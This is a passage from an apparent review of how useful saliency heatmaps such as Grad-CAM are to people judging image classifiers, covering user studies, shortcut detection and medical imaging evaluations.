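This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image patches, rather than a CNN. The team also trained a CNN on the same photographs. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed the CNN's output.

The CNN had its own shortcut, though. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded their borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). This method sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups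 of similar ones, so a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

### Judging whether a label is right

These cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the maps helped. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a controlled experiment with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a photograph with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. Another group also saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

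A third of the test photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool the network. The table shows how often participants decided correctly.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
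| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, training images helped participants significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, participants shown extremal perturbation maps or training images did significantly worse than those shown no explanation. When researchers had altered a dog picture, explanations tended to make participants accept the wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label with at least 0.55 confidence would be right 80.8% of the time. Participants who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps did better than the rule by six to eight points. But these heatmaps included the prominent-object maps, which contain no information about the classifier, so at least some of the benefit must come from something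 else, such as drawing attention to the object. On dog breeds, the corresponding rule was right 81.1% of the time, and participants with heatmaps did worse. Most of them were not dog experts and had little to add to the network's predictions.

The team repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used training images were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are very small, but the result is no evidence that expertise makes the heatmaps more useful.

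In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The team hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps believed most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. For a classifier of bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% and 55.2%.

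In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four bird species on the same photograph and chose which species was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They were better at identifying which species the network had chosen, doing so for 53.6% of the wrong predictions. These results make sense because the maps can give clues about which class the network prefers but contain no separate evidence about which class is true.

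Participants still liked having explanations. Across all the studies, they said, on average, that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

In both projects, localisation scores were poor predictors of how well people did. In Nguyen's study, the highest correlation between a map's overlap with the object and participants' accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation and participants' confidence in a prediction.

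### Learning to predict the classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea to test six kinds of heatmap with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and heatmaps. They then predicted its labels for seven new images without heatmaps. If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person's prediction after studying $K$ images with heatmaps, $\psi^{(0)}$ the prediction of someone who studied the same images without them, and $f$ the classifier, the usefulness of the heatmaps is

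$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. A control group saw maps that predict where people look and do not depend on the classifier.

The team used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, like the classifier Ribeiro and colleagues built to test LIME. Half of the pictures shown had wrong labels, so knowing the animals didn't help. Another separated two families of plants by their leaves, which look similar to a layperson. The third was an ordinary ResNet50, and participants had to predict when it would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The table combines the results of the three sessions.

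| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding patch | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the husky classifier. In the last session, participants who had studied its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the labels, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. For the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. These methods produce finer maps, which may have helped because veins and leaf edges are thin. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

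Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness did not explain these differences. The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to participants. The visual similarity between the highlighted areas of the two classes was a better predictor of usefulness. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the network detects there. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three classification tasks.

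### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Users often don't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by training networks with known faults. In one test, they added a hospital tag to all the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty age group. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to that age group more than 85% of the time. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

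If the image contained a tag, the heatmaps of both the faulty network and a normal network that ignored the tag usually highlighted it. The team compared both heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map (SSIM) was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the normal one. On dog photographs, the normal network's map was closer to the ideal, with a similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

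The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. When participants saw no explanations, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 in both groups. When they saw SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both. The maps evidently made people more doubtful, since the normal classifier got a 4, but not doubtful enough to reject the faulty one. The only median below 3 came from people who had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance.

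*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure this for any type of explanation. This need not contradict the experiment with people. A clustering program found the padding shortcut from the heatmaps for the aeroplane pictures, but the researchers who inspected the same heatmaps by eye had missed it.

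### Why some uses succeed and others fail

The maps helped most when they highlighted something people could easily name, such as "the snow" or "the face". A name like this is a complete answer to what the classifier relies on. It also suggests an experiment that can confirm the suspicion, such as pasting in a tag or adding pictures of male nurses.

A map may not help a viewer judge whether a label is correct. If a network mistakes a bee eater for a lorikeet, a map for "lorikeet" may cover the bird just as it would in a correct prediction. Three training pictures of lorikeets are more useful, because a viewer can see that the bird lacks their blue and orange pattern. For two similar breeds of dog, even this comparison is too hard for most people.

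Prior suspicion matters because it determines which images and classes a user examines. A map of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using images that contain the suspected shortcut and making maps for the class it supports. Participants in Colin's study had to work out the husky classifier's rule themselves, but every picture had a background, so every map could reveal the shortcut. A tag that appears on a fifth of the pictures in one class is much easier to miss.

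The doctor and nurse classifier was a favourable case for similar reasons. Its disappointing test result had already shown that something was wrong, and gender was an obvious possible cause. The false alarms in Adebayo's experiment are a reason to test such a suspicion by changing the images, even when the map seems to confirm it.

### Heatmaps and medical experts

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree.

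Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally located the findings best. But its overlap with the reference outline was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point they picked. The difference in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

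The network scored 0.969 at detecting support devices, such as tubes and wires, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the heatmap's hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Many tubes are thinner than a cell of the last grid, which may explain some of the misses. The network may also use other signs that a patient has a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the heatmap method is responsible for poor localisation.

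For *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography* (2025), Dusza, Banzato and colleagues asked practising veterinarians to score maps from eleven methods, applied to a ResNet18 trained on X-rays of dogs and cats. Eigen-CAM combined with gradients had the highest average score (2.57), followed by Eigen-CAM (2.52) and Grad-CAM++ (2.51). Grad-CAM scored 2.07, and XGrad-CAM came last with 1.86. The differences between methods were statistically significant for only three types of finding, including an enlarged heart. No method substantially improved the veterinarians' confidence in their diagnoses.

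The ranking is a poor guide to faithfulness, because Eigen-CAM came second without using the class score. It may not even reliably reflect the veterinarians' preferences. At the last layer of an ordinary ResNet18, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give identical maps, yet their average scores for an enlarged heart were 2.11, 2.67 and 2.00. Unless the maps came from an earlier layer, these differences must be due to chance or to the way the maps were displayed.

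Some recent medical studies report better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists examined 912 CT images. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, and their reading time fell by about 25%. However, they read each scan without the map first. Anyone is likely to be faster and more accurate on a second look, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the map. A fair test would need a group that read the scans twice without maps.

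Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray classifier, at an average of 4.39 out of 5. Even though all 100 maps came from correctly classified images, 9% visibly highlighted image artefacts. Plausible maps for correct predictions are of little use to a doctor if the maps for wrong predictions look equally plausible, as they did to many of Kim's participants.

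Experts also disagree about whether medical AI needs explanations at all. Innani and colleagues, in their 2026 recommendations for pathology, cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. For tools that predict biomarkers, the panel considered performance and generalisability essential but explainability only recommended, because a reproducible tool validated in clinical trials can be worth using even if nobody can explain each prediction. Innani and colleagues think explanations contribute strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the decision is risky. But they think a tool whose output a pathologist can inspect directly, such as an outline of the tissue, may need a different kind of validation.

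They recommend choosing the method to suit the clinical question and testing whether its explanations stay stable across scanners and tissue stains. They think clinical trust requires explanations that are faithful to the model and make medical sense.
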